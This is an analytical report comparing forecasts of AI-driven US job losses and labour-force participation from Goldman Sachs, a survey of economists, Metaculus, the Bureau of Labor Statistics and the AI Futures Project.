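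Displacing 15 million workers at an even pace over ten years would mean 125,000 a month. Employers laid off about 1.6 million people in September 2026, so this would raise layoffs by only 8%, even if every displaced worker were laid off. But Briggs expects displacement to speed up in recessions. If half of the 15 million were laid off in a single year, layoffs would rise by 625,000 a month, or 39%.

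The McKinsey Global Institute's projection is similar in size. According to Lichtenberg, the institute expects that 6 million to 16 million US workers may need to change occupation by 2035. That count would leave out an accountant who loses her job to AI and takes another accounting job.

To estimate unemployment, Briggs and Dong use a rule of thumb from past data:

rise in the unemployment rate = 0.3 × extra productivity growth per year

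If the 15% productivity gain arrives evenly over ten years, productivity grows by an extra 1.5 percentage points a year and unemployment rises by about half a point. The rise is small because most displaced workers find other jobs, and in the past the effect has disappeared within two years. In *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), Goldman Sachs estimates a rise of 0.6 points if adoption takes ten years, and warns of much larger effects if most of the adoption happens early. By the rule of thumb, unemployment would rise by 0.9 points if adoption took five years and by 1.5 points if it took three.

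Goldman assumes the ten-year period, so its model can't show when job losses will begin. Goldman expects the losses to grow only after 2027, but that is a separate judgement based on its economic outlook.

The 15% is also an assumption, and it looks increasingly cautious. When Goldman published it in 2025, the best AI models had a time horizon of about two hours. The horizon is now about a working week, but the assumption hasn't changed. Briggs and Dong may have allowed for better AI from the start, but AI that could do nearly all office work would save far more than 13% of hours.

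Forecasters who expect fewer job losses argue that technology creates new work. About 60% of US workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. This is a good reason to expect new occupations, but unlike past technologies, AI may be able to do the new jobs it creates.

### A survey of economists

Karger and colleagues asked several groups to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Participants took eight hours on average. They first judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. The economists' average probabilities were:

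- **Slow progress, 38.6%.** AI is a useful assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress, 47.4%.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress, 14.0%.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

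The scenarios describe only what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person. Participants had to estimate how quickly firms would use it.

The main measure of jobs was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It was 62% in February 2026. The table gives the economists' median forecasts.

| | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 61.5% | 59.2% |
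| Overall forecast | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| If AI progress is rapid | about 59% | 55.0% |

Participation would fall even with slow progress, partly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues therefore estimate AI's share of the fall by comparing the slow and rapid scenarios. By 2050 participation drops by 2.8 points in the slow scenario and by 7 in the rapid one. The difference of 4.2 points is 60% of the fall in the rapid scenario, a share they describe as "roughly half". With 270 million adults, 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million.

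The result depends on how far labour force participation would fall without AI. According to Karger and colleagues, the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for Congress, expects a rate of 62.2% in 2050. The rate in the rapid scenario is 7.2 percentage points lower, which means about 19 million fewer people in the labour force.

Few of these people would count as unemployed. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect unemployment of only 6% in both 2030 and 2050, because people who give up looking for work leave the labour force. The AI specialists expect 8% in 2050, still below the range Amodei warned of.

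### How a small chance of a large effect disappears in an average

The economists expect a large change if AI progress is rapid, but only a small one overall. The two forecasts are consistent. If participation is 55% in the rapid scenario and 58.3% overall, it must average about 58.8% in the other two:

14% × 55 + 86% × 58.8 = 58.3

The rapid scenario lowers the overall forecast by only about half a point. This estimate is rough because the medians of many people's forecasts don't have to add up as exactly as they do here. The next table keeps the same two outcomes and changes the probability of rapid progress.

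| Probability of rapid progress | Overall participation in 2050 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 58.8% |
| 14% | 58.3% |
| 50% | 56.9% |
| 100% | 55.0% |

The overall forecast of 58.3% is therefore a poor summary of what the economists think could happen. In the rapid scenario, their typical range for participation in 2050 runs from 45.5% to 61%, with a 10% chance of a lower figure and a 10% chance of a higher one. When Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' forecasts, participation had about a 14% chance of falling below 45% in that scenario. The scenario itself also has a 14% chance, so it adds about a 2% chance that more than half of adults will be outside the labour force. A government might want to prepare for that possibility, which barely affects the average.

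### Whether experts disagree about AI or about the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will become, and that people who agreed about its abilities would mostly agree about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues tested this and came to the opposite conclusion.

For example, suppose two economists both expect participation of 55% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 59% if it isn't. One thinks rapid progress has a 7% chance and the other 20%. Their overall forecasts are 58.7% and 58.2%, only half a point apart. Now suppose they agree that rapid progress has a 14% chance, but one expects participation of 61% after it and the other 46%. Their overall forecasts are then two points apart.

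Forecasters disagree about both the chance of rapid AI progress and what would happen in a given scenario, and each is also unsure of their own forecast. Karger and colleagues estimated how much each of these contributed to the variance, or spread, of economists' forecasts. For labor force participation in 2050, about 60% of the variance came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 40% from disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario, and only 0.2% from disagreement about the chance of rapid progress.

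The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of those two is likelier as disagreement about the economy. Two people can also interpret "rapid" differently, with one imagining AI that only just meets the description and the other imagining AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues accept that such differences could explain part of their result, but they think only a small part, because participants' written reasons suggest that they understood the scenarios similarly.

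A more important limit is that the economists who took part disagreed little about AI. Half of them put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. About 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and the researchers say their sample may lack people with the most extreme expectations. Cunningham could still be right about the public debate, in which some people expect AI to replace all office workers within a few years and others do not. Economists who think rapid progress is unlikely argue mostly about how quickly firms will adopt AI and whether new jobs will replace old ones.

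Many of the economists expected long delays. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. The survey interface also displayed past data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards past trends.

The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has since improved a great deal. Some models now finish METR's week-long programming tasks about half the time. They have probably already passed the slow scenario's programming test for 2030, though METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work. Robots are much further from the rapid scenario. A separate panel gave rapid progress a higher probability in February, but its economic forecasts were hardly different.

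One of the survey's other forecasts is easier to check early. The economists expected workers to use generative AI for 10.1% of their hours in 2030, or 12.9% if AI progress is moderate, up from about 3.4% in 2024. Bick and colleagues put the share at 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If the 2024 and 2026 figures measure the same thing, growth at a steady pace would bring the share to between 12% and 14% in 2030, which is closer to the moderate scenario than to the overall forecast of 10.1%.

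Economists have also become more openly uncertain. In July, more than 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement about AI. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, compared the situation to "driving in the fog" and said it was extraordinarily hard to anticipate what would happen next (Lichtenberg, 2026, *We are driving in the fog*).

### Metaculus and the official projections

Metaculus is a website where anyone can publish forecasts and build a record of accuracy. It combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. In early December 2026, its headline forecast was that, compared with 2025, US employment would be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035.

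These figures come from only a few dozen forecasters, with 46 for 2027, 42 for 2030 and 61 for 2035, according to Metaculus's statistics page. That page lags behind the main site and gives different medians of 0%, −0.9% and −2.2%, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For 2035, the combined forecast gives only a 50% chance that the change will be between −11% and +5%.

The forecasts for individual occupations are more useful for the question of expertise, because some also cover pay. The table shows the expected changes between 2025 and 2035. The pay figures are presumably adjusted for inflation, since pay for all employees is forecast to rise only 3% in ten years.

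| Occupation | Employment | Range with a 50% chance | Forecasters (employment) | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | +11.8% | +1% to +29% | 56 | +10.8% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −5.2% | −19% to +8% | 53 | no forecast |
| Designers | −7.9% | −26% to +6% | 50 | +4.2% |
| Financial specialists | −9.7% | −27% to +4% | 48 | +10.0% |
| Software developers | −10.4% | −32% to +5% | 61 | +9.7% |

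Metaculus forecasters expect fewer software developers and financial specialists, but expect those who remain to earn more, as happened to accounting clerks after 1980. The forecasts don't suggest that their expertise will become cheap. Part of the expected rise in pay could come from firms employing fewer juniors. Only 38 or 39 people made the pay forecasts for these two occupations.

The forecasters also expect job losses to lag behind AI's progress. One of Metaculus' five professional forecasters expects the O-ring effect and new kinds of jobs to limit losses until 2030, and AI's progress to outweigh both by 2035. Another expects new companies built around AI to take several years to displace older ones. The median forecast is that 52% of workers will use AI daily in 2030 and 67% in 2035, up from about 15% in May 2026.

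In *Employment Projections* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of US jobs will rise by 3.5%, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. If employment fell by 4% instead, there would be almost 13 million fewer jobs than the Bureau projects.

But the Bureau's method cannot produce a forecast of mass job losses. Its economists assume full employment in 2035, so the projected number of jobs depends mainly on how many people want to work. The Bureau says its employment projections wouldn't change if AI raised productivity equally in every industry. Its economists also assume that technology will improve at its historical pace, and the Bureau says its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

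The official figures are more informative about which occupations will grow. The Bureau expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 4%, or about 752,000. TechInformed reports that customer service jobs are projected to fall by 5% and web developer jobs to grow by nearly 4%. The Bureau also expects computer and mathematical occupations to grow by 7.3%, while Metaculus forecasters expect about 10% fewer software developers. Comparing these two forecasts with actual employment would help show whether cheaper software increases demand for the people who make it.

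Metaculus treats the official figure of about 3% growth as a rough guide to what would happen with little or no AI, and uses it to argue that AI causes most of the decline it forecasts. But when Metaculus asked what would happen to employment if AI stopped improving on benchmarks, the median answer for 2035 was growth of only 0.7%, which gives reason to doubt that argument. The forecasts compare as follows, using figures from the statistics page:

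| Forecast of employment in 2035 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|
| Official projection | +3.5% |
| Metaculus, if AI stops improving | +0.7% |
| Metaculus, overall | −2.2% |

Further progress in AI therefore explains only about half of the gap between the official projection and Metaculus' overall forecast. The rest could come from the spread of existing AI, a smaller workforce, or forecasters' greater pessimism than the Bureau's for other reasons. The comparison is rough because the two Metaculus questions had different forecasters.

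Metaculus has a good record on the questions it has been able to score. But its questions about AI and jobs cover a longer period than most, and nobody will know for almost a decade how accurate the 2035 forecasts were.

### Dates for AI that can do the work

The AI Futures Project uses trends in AI research to forecast what AI will be able to do. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. In their November 2026 update, they also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and so able to automate all white-collar work.

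Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's earlier model relied on METR's time horizons, so they had to decide how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers. Because nobody knows the answer, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added a method that uses "uplift", or how many times faster AI makes programmers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles. For example, if programmers now work 1.5 times as fast as without AI, uplift minus one is 0.5. If that doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast as without AI after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months.

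The November update relies most on a METR estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, but would not be surprised if the total speed-up were between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They extrapolated this and other trends in several ways, and most of the resulting dates for AI that can replace human researchers fall between February 2027 and mid-2028.

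In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the group now thinks AI has achieved. This is evidence that AI research is going faster than even optimists expected, but it also means that the forecasts depend heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company. Lifland and colleagues warn that their hastily published analysis may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

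They want companies and governments to slow AI development down, so the forecast could fail because people took it seriously.

### From capable AI to lost jobs

A date for capable AI becomes a date for job losses only with further assumptions:

date of job losses = date AI can do the work + time for firms to adopt it + time for employers to cut jobs

AI must also be cheap enough to replace people, which a shortage of computing power could delay.

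In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a separate forecast for adoption. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives the gap a 25% chance of being shorter than three years and a 50% chance of being shorter than ten.

He starts with the personal computer, which came into use in most jobs about 20 years after it could have been invaluable in them. He halves this gap for AI because AI has spread faster so far. The gap could be shorter still if AI can set itself up in a firm, doing the work of the IT department and training the staff. It could be longer if regulators resist, although he notes that they have delayed Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

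Combining Alexander's probabilities with the November forecast gives about a 9% chance that capable AI arrives before 2028 (35%) and that adoption takes less than three years (25%).

| Chance of capable AI before 2028 | AI does half of knowledge work by the end of 2030 | By the end of 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 9% | 18% |
| 65% | 16% | 33% |

These figures are lower bounds, since they leave out AI that arrives in 2028 or later. They also assume that the speed of adoption doesn't depend on when AI arrives. Lifland and colleagues would probably expect faster adoption, because the AI they describe is more capable than the AI in Alexander's definition. Still, the table shows how much a forecast about jobs can depend on the assumed speed of adoption. Someone who accepted every date from the AI Futures Project could still think it unlikely that AI will do half of knowledge work by 2030.

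Even if AI did half of all knowledge work, half of the jobs would not necessarily disappear at once, because demand for the work could grow and employers could wait for people to leave instead of laying them off.

The forecasts therefore measure different things and treat the lag differently.

| Forecast | When made | Outcome measured | Assumed lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, reported by Lichtenberg | October 2026 | Up to 9% of workers displaced, and employment another 3% lower from slower hiring | About ten years for adoption, with larger effects after 2027 |
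| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | Participation of 58.3% in 2050, or 55% with rapid AI progress | Each economist's own; many expected decades |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | Employment up 1% in 2027, down 0.5% in 2030 and down 4% in 2035 | Each forecaster's own; most of the decline comes after 2030 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | August 2026 | Employment up 3.5% by 2035 | Gradual change, as in the past |
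| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 of AI able to do all white-collar work | None, because the forecast covers only AI's abilities |
| Astral Codex Ten | By mid-2026 | Time until AI does half of knowledge jobs | 25% chance of under three years and 50% chance of under ten, once AI can do 90% of them |
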